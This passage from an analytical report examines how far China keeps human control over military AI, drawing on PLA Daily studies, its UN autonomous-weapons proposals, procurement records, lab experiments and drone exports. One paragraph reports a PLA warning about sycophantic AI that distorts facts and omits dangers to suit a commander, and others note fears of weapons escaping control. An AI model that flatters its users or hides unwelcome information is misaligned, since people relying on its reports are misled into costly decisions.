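This is compatible with Lim's finding that writers in *PLA Daily* describe a progression from a human in the loop, to on the loop, to out of the loop, with commanders delegating "bounded autonomy" and keeping the authority to intervene. For example, an officer might order a swarm of drones to destroy the radars on an island before dawn and let the drones divide the targets among themselves. Most of these writers would probably say the officer made the decision to strike, but an American who thinks human control means a person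 approving each strike would say the drones made it.

Human command in this sense means delegating decisions to machines within set limits, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also permits. Unlike a newspaper article, however, the directive is binding on the people who design and use American weapons.

Takagi reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 referred to the military use of AI. Of these, 40 saw a use for it in military decision-making and 27 in unmanned weapons. Americans who worry about Chinese killer robots may therefore be overlooking Chinese theorists' greater interest in software that helps a headquarters make decisions faster.

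Some of the articles predict a large role for AI in command. Takagi describes a forecast in three phases. In the first, a commander preparing for battle asks a language model about similar wars in history. In the second, the model drafts reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, AI is used throughout, from planning to combat, and dominates battlefield decisions. One argument Takagi found is that AI will probably reach this phase, because language models already outscore most people on professional exams and so might come to surpass most commanders. Another is that AI will one day fight so well that only another AI can defeat it.

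These quotations appeared in the military's own newspaper, but they are forecasts about what AI may become. Other articles that Takagi reviewed call for keeping a human in the loop and describe people as the supreme rulers of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. An analyst who quoted only the forecasts could make it seem that China is abandoning human control.

These studies agree partly because they draw on the same source, *PLA Daily*, so their agreement does not amount to several independent confirmations. Lim's collection almost certainly includes all of Takagi's articles, since both used the newspaper and Lim's period includes 2023. Wang and colleagues also used it, alongside 16 journals.

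### Why PLA writers want a person in command

The reason Lim found most consistently is responsibility. A 2025 *PLA Daily* article argued that AI cannot settle who holds authority in war, because only a human commander can bear the risk and the responsibility. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues similarly in an article that Wang and colleagues cite. He says that because a model can't bear responsibility for what happens, its users must learn its limits and establish clearly who is accountable.

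CNA's researchers also found writers who gave Maoist reasons for keeping humans in command. Mao Zedong taught in 1938 that weapons are important in war but people decide the outcome, and this is still orthodoxy in an army that the party founded. A 2018 article in Lim's collection calls the human the "leading factor" in war however far AI advances. Even if such statements are ritual, they have a practical effect, because an officer who wanted to argue in print that machines should command would have to contradict Mao.

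The third reason is that AI is unreliable. The writers Takagi reviewed warn that unmanned weapons may slip out of control, that biased training data may cause malfunctions, and that machines that do not understand the laws of war may kill innocent people indiscriminately. Writers covered in the RAND study warn that an enemy could feed AI false signals, maps and videos. They also worry about "information cocoons", in which officers look only at what the software shows them, and about errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to check for them.

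Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports a more recent worry, raised in a *PLA Daily* article, about AI models that distort facts to suit their users. If a commander already favors an attack on the left flank, such a model may play down reports of mines there and leave out alternatives. The article called this a "severe threat" and linked it to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage. The commander would keep the final authority but lack much of the information he needs to use it well.

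The two larger studies differ on how much PLA writers worry about losing control of AI. Takagi found extensive discussion of this risk in *PLA Daily* in 2023, along with the danger that fast machines could escalate a crisis. Wang and colleagues found little about either in writing from 2024 and the first half of 2025. This may be because they drew heavily on technical journals, which cover algorithms more than strategy. Rong and Hu still raised both dangers during that period.

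None of this makes the PLA reluctant to adopt AI. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that a *PLA Daily* commentary cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in urging the PLA to integrate AI faster. The newspaper's editors print both warnings about AI and demands for more of it, much as the Pentagon's leaders praise both speed and human judgment.

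If AI became dependable, the argument from unreliability would no longer hold. Some of the writers Takagi discusses admit this, promising human supremacy only until the "technological singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. The arguments from responsibility and from Mao don't depend on how good the software is. A PLA that relied mainly on the argument from unreliability would be more likely to change its mind about human command over the next few years, so Lim's finding that *PLA Daily* justifies human command mostly by responsibility is somewhat reassuring.

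Party control gives Xi another reason to want people in charge. In the July speech, he asked for more unmanned technology but also demanded that "the gun" always obey the party, according to Xinhua's Chinese account. A weapon that picks its own targets is hard to reconcile with that demand. Yet officers seldom make this argument in print. Lim found that articles defending human command used operational language, about commanders and battlefields, well over 20 times as often as the language of party control. He warns against reading too much into the ratio, because in China an argument about professional responsibility can also serve a political purpose, such as protecting officers' standing from algorithms or political rivals.

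Party control can also be a reason to adopt AI. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, concludes that intelligentization aims at "highly centralized" decision-making. If software lets Beijing watch every brigade, leaders can take decisions away from colonels. Robert Work saw the same attraction in autonomous weapons in 2016. But if decisions move from colonels to leaders in Beijing, humans are still making them.

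### Testing the argument from the purges

The most serious argument against believing *PLA Daily* is that Xi may turn to machines because he does not trust his officers. On 24 January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to Lim, five of the six men Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone by August. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, was a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

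The PLA itself has doubts about the officers who remain. It has long complained of the "five incapables", which Wang and colleagues list as officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy their forces or cope with surprises.

CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, connects these doubts to AI. According to Lim, the three drew on thousands of PLA procurement requests and concluded that China's leaders, who do not fully trust the chain of command, may use decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim goes further and suggests that Xi may be betting that AI can offset the damage done by his own purges.

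PLA writers offer almost no support for this. Lim found hardly any in *PLA Daily*, none of CNA's 52 articles proposed using AI to make up for weak officers, and Wang and colleagues raise the idea only as a question for future research. But the lack of published support is weak evidence against it, because no officer could easily publish an article saying that the chairman distrusts his generals and plans to work around them, even if it were true.

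A better objection is that the drive for AI began before the purges. *PLA Daily* was already printing hundreds of articles a year about AI in 2018, and Xi had adopted the three-step formula by 2020. He didn't pick the members of this commission until 2022. Purging them may still have sped up the drive.

China's purchases of decision-support software are also not evidence that its leaders distrust their officers. The United States was not purging its generals when it gave all of its regional commands such a system. It did so because modern sensors produce more data than any staff can read. A Chinese leader with complete faith in his officers would want the software for the same reason.

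The motives behind the purges are uncertain too. Lim notes that some analysts think Zhang and Liu clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization, which would mean their removal reflected a policy dispute more than a judgment on human commanders. He also cites Joel Wuthnow, who expects the disruption to be temporary and better-credentialed commanders to arrive in the late 2020s. If Wuthnow is right, any need Xi has for a substitute for human commanders will shrink.

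Lim himself gives a reason the substitution would work badly. Software that advises commanders depends on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel, and frightened officers falsify them. Suppose a brigade commander whose superior has just disappeared reports that 90 percent of his vehicles are fit for combat when the true figure is 60. A human chief of staff who knows him might be suspicious, but a planning system would assign him a mission for a brigade at 90 percent. Systems that work mainly from sensor data, such as those that recognize ships in satellite images, are much less exposed to this problem.

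China's leaders know about the false reporting. Disciplinary rules the commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". In *PLA Daily*, Lim found some 340 articles on AI and data quality, and a growing number on fabricated data. He found none that connected the pressure of the purges to the data that military AI would depend on. Perhaps nobody in the PLA has noticed the connection, or nobody is allowed to write about it. Lim acknowledges that open sources can't settle which. If Xi has noticed it, he has reason to distrust military AI as well as his officers.

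Even if the argument from the purges is right, it does not show that China is giving up human control over force, because it concerns software that advises headquarters. If Xi stopped listening to his generals and relied on an AI's advice, the decision to attack would still be his, although fewer people could tell him he was wrong. That is a serious danger, but a different one from drones choosing their own targets with nobody setting limits. Fear of disloyal officers could even make Xi more cautious about such drones, since an officer he doesn't trust could launch them too.

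The argument would be much stronger with evidence such as an order letting a system act on its own recommendations while a command post was vacant, or a record of the PLA punishing officers who overruled the software. Lim, CNA, and Wang and colleagues report no such evidence, though the PLA would be unlikely to publish it.

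## Reading China's position at the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since at least 2018, China's diplomats at the CCW have described the weapons that their proposed ban would cover. Proposing a ban requires that detail, whereas a writer in *PLA Daily* can insist on human command without defining it. The diplomats' papers don't bind the PLA, but they are the most exact public account of which weapons Beijing says it would give up.

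### How China arrived at five traits

At the CCW's review conference in December 2016, China circulated *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016). According to an automated summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies, the paper urged states to agree on what an autonomous weapon is and supported a legally binding protocol. Chinese diplomats were still asking for both in 2025.

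By 2018 China had its own definition of autonomous weapons, built on five traits. In December 2021 Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented a broader paper on military AI and said that "great powers" especially should show restraint, as the South China Morning Post reported. In August 2022, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) turned the five traits into a two-tier proposal under which states would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. China suggested a treaty against weapons with all five traits, modeled on the CCW protocol that bans blinding lasers.

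### Why the ban would cover almost nothing

Suppose an officer launches the tank-hunting drone from the earlier example, this time without a radio link. The drone selects its own target, stops searching after forty minutes, and runs software that cannot learn in flight.

| Trait in China's 2022 paper | The drone | Does it have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: a sufficient lethal charge and means | Carries a charge that can destroy a tank | Yes |
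| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Nobody can reach it after launch | Yes, counting from launch |
| Impossibility of termination: no way to end the operation once it starts | A timer ends the search after forty minutes | Probably not |
| Indiscriminate killing: kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Attacks only what looks like a tank | No |
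| Evolution: learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Runs software that engineers fixed before launch | No |

The drone has two of the five traits, so it escapes the ban.

Two of the answers are open to dispute. The officer who chose the riverbank and pressed the launch button arguably exercised control during part of the task, in which case the drone lacks the second trait as well. Nobody can call the drone back during its forty minutes, and a critic could fairly say that a timer is no substitute for a person who can stop it. China's wording doesn't specify who or what must be able to end the operation. But even if we count both disputed traits as present, the drone has only three traits.

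A much worse weapon would also fall outside the ban. If engineers removed the timer and set the drone to hunt anyone carrying a rifle, using recognition software so poor that it attacked farmers with hoes, it would arguably have four of the five traits. The ban still wouldn't cover it, because its software stays fixed. It would be banned only if the engineers let it teach itself abilities they did not expect, and few commanders would want a weapon like that.

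China's ban clearly covers only weapons that have all five traits. Any weapon with the fourth trait would already be illegal to use, because international humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks.

China did write that the traits of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" these five. On a generous reading, other traits could also make a weapon unacceptable. It could also mean that a weapon needs all five traits and perhaps more, which would make the ban even narrower. In a glossary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a leading Beijing university, unacceptable weapons meet the five traits but are not limited to them, which fits the narrower reading better. The next paragraph of China's paper also proposes banning only weapons with "all of the five characteristics".

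*China's position on autonomous weapons* reports that Chinese delegates reject the criticism that China's ban is narrow. They said technology could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That reasonably answers anyone who thinks such weapons are science fiction. But a weapon with no human oversight could still distinguish tanks from buses and run fixed software, so China's ban would not cover it.

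The 2022 paper also makes the practical argument that the more technologies the talks cover, the more states will disagree and the harder it will be to reach a result. This has some force in a body where one objection can block a text, but it doesn't explain why the ban must apply only to weapons that learn. A ban on every lethal weapon that nobody can stop would also be simple and would cover far more weapons.

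### What the second tier requires

Under China's proposal, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must comply with humanitarian law and always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it "at any time", which describes a human on the loop.

The forty-minute drone fails this test because nobody can suspend it after launch. China would therefore neither ban it nor accept it. The paper divides autonomous weapons into two categories and doesn't explain what should happen to those that fit neither.

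Taken literally, the second tier is stricter than American policy. Directive 3000.09 lets a drone attack while out of contact with its operator, provided it stays within the time and area its commander intended. China's text would require a working link, or some other means of stopping the drone, for the whole flight. Quoting only the five traits would make China look much more permissive than the full paper does.

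Outside analysts usually describe the tier more loosely. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, describes China as allowing any weapon that lacks one of the five traits, as long as it has "appropriate" human involvement. On that reading the drone is probably acceptable, because an officer set its limits. But the word "appropriate" does not appear in the 2022 paper, and Mako attributes it to China's position more generally. Which version Beijing would defend in a negotiation matters a good deal, because a weapon can fail the "at any time" standard, whereas "appropriate" could mean almost anything, as it does in the Pentagon's directive.

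China also left itself room by proposing in its paper that each country decide on its own measures "based on their own national situation", which would leave China alone to judge the PLA's drones. China is a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, but Mako notes that China reveals very little about its reviews. In the paper, China also asks the experts to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. This is not a sign that China is unusually lax, since the American directive uses similar distinctions to exempt some defensive systems from senior review.

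### Waiting for conditions to ripen

In October 2025, China's delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that it would support negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature" (also translated as "ripe"), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Chinese text, *中国代表团在第80届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*, is clearer that states must first agree on the weapons' defining characteristics, the scope of regulation, and related matters.

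It is sensible for China to want a definition before a treaty, but the forum works by consensus, so no definition can be agreed without China. China could therefore insist on the five traits indefinitely while still supporting a treaty in principle.

On 6 November 2025 the same committee voted on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument in time for the CCW's review conference a year later. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, 156 states voted in favor, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The abstention matches China's stated policy of supporting a treaty, but not yet. China also gave up nothing by abstaining, because the resolution would have passed however it voted. If the abstention were evidence that China is dropping limits, the American vote against the resolution would be stronger evidence that the United States is doing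 so.

China did little to speed up the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists working papers from India, Brazil, Czechia and others, but none from China. The United States submitted one alone and another with ten partners. That November, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's annual meeting called for "substantive progress as soon as possible" in the expert talks but did not mention a treaty. The paper covered the whole convention, with a good deal on clearing landmines, so the omission may mean little.

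In September 2026 the experts adopted a report by consensus. When the group's Dutch chair presented it the following week, he said it included a characterization of autonomous weapons and a requirement for human judgment and control. States had now agreed, at least roughly, on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which was part of what China had asked for, but they had not agreed on which weapons to ban.

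The report had become weaker on the last day. Xinhua's correspondent 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed a Washington Post account of how American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed. These included requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably and that people review an AI system's chosen targets before a strike. China had itself called for reliable weapons in 2022.

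The preparatory meeting for the review conference opened a few days after the report's adoption. China said there that it favored new rules for emerging technologies, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a machine-made transcript. In the next day's United Nations transcript, Austria complained of last-minute deletions by a few delegations and asked for a mandate to negotiate, while China welcomed the report without complaint and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate". Under consensus, only a mutually acceptable mandate can pass, so the phrase commits China to very little.

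China seems to have gone somewhat further at the review conference in November, which ended with a weak mandate after Russia objected to treaty negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. China was not among the seven countries leading the push for a binding treaty within a year, nor among those the summary names as resisting one. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, also names the United States and Russia, not China, as examples of arms producers that weakened the result.

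"Support or willingness" is a broad phrase. The same summary applies it to European and NATO states generally, though it names Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a nonbinding agreement. It includes no quotes from Chinese delegates. So China was publicly open to a protocol in November 2026, but it's unclear whether it wanted negotiations to start at once or would have accepted a ban on anything beyond the five traits.

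### Restraint, freedom to develop, or pressure on Washington

China may sincerely want restraint, may want to keep its freedom to develop autonomous weapons, or may be using the talks to pressure the United States. These motives can coexist, but they lead us to expect different conduct.

A government that wanted broad restraint would propose a ban that limited its own military. It would probably have voted for the 2025 resolution, and it might have protested when others deleted safeguards. China did none of these things. Its silence in September is weak evidence, because a state that insisted on restoring the deleted passages risked losing the whole report, and even Austria accepted the result. The definition is much stronger evidence, because China wrote it and has kept to it for years.

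China is more plausibly sincere about a narrower concern. The five traits describe a weapon that has escaped everyone's control, and Chinese leaders may really be afraid of one. When the defense ministry's spokesman called for human control in March 2026, he said it was needed to avoid "technological runaway", Xinhua reported. The party's demand for obedience from its army also suggests this fear. Its leaders could fear such a weapon and still want swarms that choose their own targets while an officer watches.

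If China mainly wants freedom to develop weapons, we would expect it to favor a narrow ban, leave everything else to national discretion, give reasons to wait, and avoid even nonbinding pledges that might embarrass it later. The record contains all of these. According to Reuters reports cited in *Silver Tongued* (Ellis, 2026), China opted out of a "blueprint" for military AI that some sixty countries endorsed in 2024, and both China and the United States opted out of another joint declaration in February 2026. The 2022 paper warns that general prohibitions may undermine countries' legitimate defense. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

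This explanation accounts less well for China's support for any treaty at all, since Russia and the United States have shown that a major power can simply vote no. Most likely, China supports a very narrow treaty because doing so improves its reputation while giving up almost nothing. China also risked little by being willing to negotiate in November, because Russia had been stalling from the opening day and could block any mandate by itself.

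There is also some evidence that China uses the subject against Washington. Li's 2021 remarks about great powers included a warning against seeking "absolute military superiority", almost certainly aimed at the United States. The defense ministry's statement in March answered a question about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies. Xinhua relayed the Washington Post's story to Chinese readers and added that the Pentagon was revising its own directive. But Xinhua's headline named both Russia and the United States, and China's delegates criticized neither country when they welcomed the report in September.

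China's five-trait definition makes poor propaganda. A government that mainly wanted to embarrass Washington would propose a broad ban that American diplomats would have to reject. China's ban is so narrow that the United States could accept it and keep practically every weapon it has or plans. The wish to apply pressure may explain when Chinese officials speak and whom they have in mind, but it doesn't explain why they proposed such a narrow ban.

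In a master's thesis from a university in Taiwan, Ellis compares 15 Chinese documents for international audiences with 16 for domestic ones. Ellis concludes that Beijing deliberately hedges, promising regulation abroad while keeping flexibility at home. The contrast may be real, but it can't prove that anyone planned it, since diplomats and officers write for different purposes in every country. The two audiences also hear similar things about human control, as Lim's counts of *PLA Daily* articles showed.

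The definition is the part of the record that best distinguishes between the explanations. We would expect it from a government protecting its freedom to develop weapons, and would be surprised to see it from one seeking broad restraint. The abstention and the willingness expressed in November barely help distinguish between them, because a government with any of these motives could have done both without harming its aims.

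Protecting that freedom is very different from abandoning human control. A military would also want a narrow ban if it planned to have an officer watch every swarm, or to set strict limits on how long and where its weapons could operate.

The talks that follow the November conference could produce better evidence. China could drop the learning requirement from its definition, or propose restoring the clause that had people review targets before a strike. Either step could require the PLA to give something up, unlike anything China has proposed so far.

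## Checking Chinese practice: procurement, experiments and exports

China has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so outsiders can't watch the PLA use AI weapons in combat, recover one from a battlefield, or count the strikes that went wrong. Foreign armies fly Chinese drones in combat, but under their own orders. The remaining evidence is the PLA's procurement requests, its researchers' experiments, Chinese firms' exports, and state media footage. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research, concludes that reliable information is too scarce to measure accurately how far the PLA has built AI into its forces.

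### What the PLA asks companies to build

Much of what the public knows about China's purchases of military AI comes from CSET, the Georgetown center. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, which describe what a buyer wants and invite companies to bid. The PLA published them in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. They defined "AI-related" broadly, so the requests cover virtual reality equipment and factory robots as well as targeting software.

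American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, engaging, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests concerned the first three. For example, the PLA wanted sonar software that recognizes submarines and image software that spots camouflaged soldiers. A few requests dealt more directly with weapons, such as those for terminal guidance to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and to improve how torpedoes home in.

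Other requests were for command software. One system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others would read the world's news and social media to predict political tension and unrest.

Probasco and colleagues deliberately gave no counts by task, because many requests were vague and others covered several tasks at once. Their study therefore doesn't show what share of Chinese military AI goes to decision support, or to weapons that attack without approval. An older CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), found that about 1.9 percent of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020 related to AI or autonomy, and that intelligent and autonomous vehicles accounted for more than a third of the AI contracts. The vehicle figure is six years old, counts contracts rather than money, and may include vehicles that find their own way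 but carry only a camera. It therefore doesn't show how much of China's military AI budget goes to weapons that attack without approval.

The scarcity of requests about engaging targets in the *Wish List* sample offers little reassurance, because the sample covers weapons poorly. Probasco and colleagues largely left out robotics and autonomous vehicles, which they are saving for later papers, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. The sample also lacks classified purchases. Requests for machines that attack by themselves would probably fall into these missing categories.

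None of the quoted requests on command and targeting specifies whether a person must approve a strike. The closest is a request for software to coordinate autonomous systems, which mentions "human or agent scheduling", apparently meaning that either a person or a program could assign the tasks. This omission is weak evidence either way, because a company building a sonar classifier does not need to know who may fire the torpedo, and an army would normally put that rule in its orders. A request for fire-control software that required a confirmation button, or ruled one out, would be much more informative.

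A request for a system also doesn't mean that the PLA bought it or that it worked. Many of the requested projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting and expected some of them to fail. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organizations in the same two years. Because the PLA may not publish every award, the ratio of awards to requests, about one-third, doesn't establish what share of its requests it went ahead with. Probasco and colleagues say they don't know which projects produced anything the PLA adopted.

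Readers can't easily check the documents either. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withholds references to individual ones because they are sensitive. Reuters reviewed Chinese tenders and patents for a story carried by BusinessWorld and found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, but it could not verify all the tenders that another research group had seen.

The *Foreign Affairs* article by the same three CSET researchers draws on three years of requests and says the PLA is prototyping AI that can pilot unmanned combat vehicles and "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space". It also describes drone swarms in development that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate attacks. These systems are much closer to autonomous weapons than anything in the *Wish List*. But the article does not say what share of the requests were for such systems, or whether a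 swarm needs an officer's order to begin an attack.

The article then contrasts the American rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" with the risk that the PLA "may be tempted" to let decision-support software stand in for its inexperienced officers. A fair comparison would set the American rule beside China's secret regulations, or compare how tempted each military is to rely on the software. The pace of strikes on Iran suggests that the US military faces this temptation too.

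### Obstacles that Chinese experts describe

The PLA looks confident in its purchasing documents, but Chinese specialists sound much less confident when writing for one another. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defense industry wrote another 16.

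Many of them complained about data. Authors from a naval academy wrote that the PLA still kept some of its records on paper. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war in over four decades and so had little combat data for training weapons. Exercises are a poor replacement because they lack the scale and intensity of a real battle. A recognition system trained on them might learn what a Chinese tank looks like on a dry training ground, then fail to recognize an enemy tank half covered in mud and netting.

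The lack of a recent war thus limits both the PLA and the people who study it. The PLA may be trying to learn from the war in Ukraine, since one request in CSET's collection was for software to translate Ukrainian texts, documents and images.

The experts also shared the fears about control and civilian deaths that Takagi found in *PLA Daily*, and one article called for restrictions on deploying military AI because of doubts about controlling it. But Bresnick found that most of them still wanted China to develop the technology because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

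He warns that the authors' perceptions may not match reality, and that some of them had no access to sensitive programs. The articles are also old for this field. The latest date from December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Better models have probably fixed some of the problems they describe, such as AI's trouble with abstract concepts, but can't supply records of battles that China has not fought. On balance, the articles are some evidence against a rapid handover to machines. They also fit the cheap, short projects in the procurement data, which is how an army would buy AI if it wasn't sure what would work.

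### An AI commander confined to the laboratory

In May 2024, researchers at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang described a virtual commander in a Chinese journal. They gave it supreme authority over all branches of the PLA in large computer war games. Chen reported on the project for the South China Morning Post in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*.

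EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that the researchers' paper cited a shortage of human commanders to take part in simulations. The researchers were addressing that shortage, not trying to show that a machine could lead the PLA. A war game is more useful if staff can run it hundreds of times, and no general has time for that. The software imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and personality, including his flaws. This makes sense for a stand-in, but the PLA would have little reason to copy those flaws if it wanted to replace its commanders.

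The virtual commander had supreme command only over simulated forces in a war game. Chen reported that China forbids AI to lead real forces. He attributed the ban to party control, under which only the Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA. This is consistent with Lim's finding that the PLA insists on human command in its publications.

Another sentence in Chen's article deserves more attention than the experiment. He wrote that as AI becomes able to make independent decisions, forward units such as drones and robot dogs are getting more freedom of movement "and the power to fire", while humans keep command at headquarters. If the PLA has given robot dogs permission to fire without approval, that would be direct evidence about Chinese practice, of which there is otherwise almost none. But Chen presented the claim as background and named no unit, weapon or order. It is worth following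 up, but it shouldn't count for much until somebody finds such an order.

### An AI assistant for battalion commanders

The second experiment involved a software agent for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. A team led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology published a paper on it on 12 March 2026. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), the agent combines language models with live battlefield data. It sorts incoming reports, highlights the most serious dangers, and shows the commander what information is still missing.

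During a landing, for example, one company might report that it is under fire from a ridge while another has been silent for ten minutes. The agent would put the ridge at the top of the commander's screen and flag the silent company. The commander would still have to decide whether to shell the ridge. In the reported test, the software did not choose targets or fire weapons.

The researchers compared the agent with five military experts in a simulated amphibious assault. The experts had an average of 12 years' service and a background in amphibious warfare research, so they may not have been the experienced commanders described in the headlines. Five is also a very small sample. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* covers the same test, but the two outlets disagree about what the results mean.

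| | CW Pakistan | The Defense Post |
|---|---|---|
| What was 43 percent faster | The command team, compared with its own earlier pace | The AI, compared with experienced commanders |
| What was over 90 percent accurate | Recalling vital data despite jamming | Identifying relevant information |
| The system's status | Embedded in a command platform | In testing |

On the first reading, a tool helped people work faster, while on the second, a machine did their job faster than they did. Only the second gives any reason to think that the people might be unnecessary. The number is also unclear. If a decision used to take 100 seconds, "43 percent faster" could mean that it now takes 57 seconds or about 70, depending on whether the researchers measured time or speed. Neither outlet reports whether the faster decisions were better.

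The South China Morning Post ran the headline *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*. It opened the story more cautiously, saying that China has "reportedly" deployed the agent and describing it as designed to sit beside battalion commanders. The tent in the headline is part of a simulated assault. Embedding the software in a command platform could be the first step toward issuing it to battalions, but it could also mean only that the researchers installed it on one test system.

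The same newspaper has exaggerated this kind of research before. It once reported, based on a paper in the same Chinese journal, that PLA researchers had tested a "military AI" on commercial chatbots with no human involvement. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* compared the story with the paper and called the story a complete misrepresentation. There was no standalone military AI, and the so-called experiments were prompts and answers. The correction came only after Baidu, which makes one of the chatbots, had lost billions of dollars in market value. That episode doesn't show that the 2026 story is wrong, but it is a good reason to check the original paper before citing any of the numbers.

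### The Blowfish helicopter drone

In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the American defense secretary, told a conference on AI that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including in lethal strikes. He didn't name a product, but press coverage identified one as the Blowfish, a small unmanned helicopter made by Ziyan, a company in Zhuhai. Headlines soon claimed that China was exporting killer robots to the Middle East.

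The claim comes from a Ziyan sales brochure, which Gregory Allen, an American analyst, quoted in a study earlier that year. The company claimed that the Blowfish autonomously performs complex combat missions, including reconnaissance and precision strikes. Customers could choose machine guns or missiles. The brochure did not specify who picks the target. Its description could fit a helicopter that flies itself to coordinates an operator typed in and then fires at them, or one that searches for people to shoot.

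In May 2019, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a fuller account of the helicopters. It said a group of them could take off at the push of a button, avoid one another in the air and fly to a designated target. Once ordered to attack, they would engage the target together, autonomously. In that description, a person designates the target and orders the attack, and the helicopters work out how to carry it out. A helicopter that did only this would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

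The evidence of a sale is weaker. Journalists reported at the time that the United Arab Emirates had bought the Blowfish and that Ziyan was negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Even a signed contract would show only that a customer wanted the helicopter. The version sold might lack some of the functions in the brochure, and the buyer might never switch on others.

On *demonstrated function*, no public test or combat report appears to show a Blowfish choosing and attacking a target by itself. *Compliance by Design III* (Gerald Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) finds that the armed drones China has exported so far are not fully autonomous. They are mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting.

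Esper's wording was defensible because he said "advertised", but others tend to drop that word when they repeat the claim. The brochure, the American study, the speech and the headlines all seem to go back to Ziyan's sales department, though an analyst could mistake them for four independent sources for a fully autonomous Chinese export.

### Who checks the weapons

A legal review during development might have settled what the Blowfish could do, but China's reviews are largely hidden. A few very large state-owned companies dominate the Chinese arms industry, and party committees inside them shape their priorities. Military exports need approval from the government and the Central Military Commission, and buyers of sensitive goods must certify who will use them and for what. These export procedures control who gets a weapon, but they don't necessarily establish whether its software can distinguish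 soldiers from civilians.

Mako judges weapons by whether engineers build the law of armed conflict into them from the start. In a drone, this might mean a function that aborts an attack, a log of why the software chose each target, or a minimum level of certainty for firing. He finds little public evidence that Chinese designers include such features early on. He writes that some programs reportedly keep a person in the loop for the final decision to engage, but he doesn't name them.

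Mako's evidence shows that the Chinese system is opaque. He also concludes that it puts speed and military advantage ahead of the law, but he bases this mostly on the incentives that companies and the party face. Those incentives are real, but an industry that left out safeguards would look much the same from outside as one that treated them as military secrets. Mako concedes that strict central control could in theory impose uniform legal standards on every manufacturer. He also admits that Western systems are not uniformly transparent, although he considers their reviews more institutionalized and more open to outside scrutiny.

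He sees "little reason to believe" that Beijing will show meaningful restraint in exporting more autonomous systems. The export record he describes, in which drones remain remotely piloted, doesn't support this forecast. It doesn't count strongly against it either, since China may not have had a fully autonomous drone worth selling.

### The forecast for 2025

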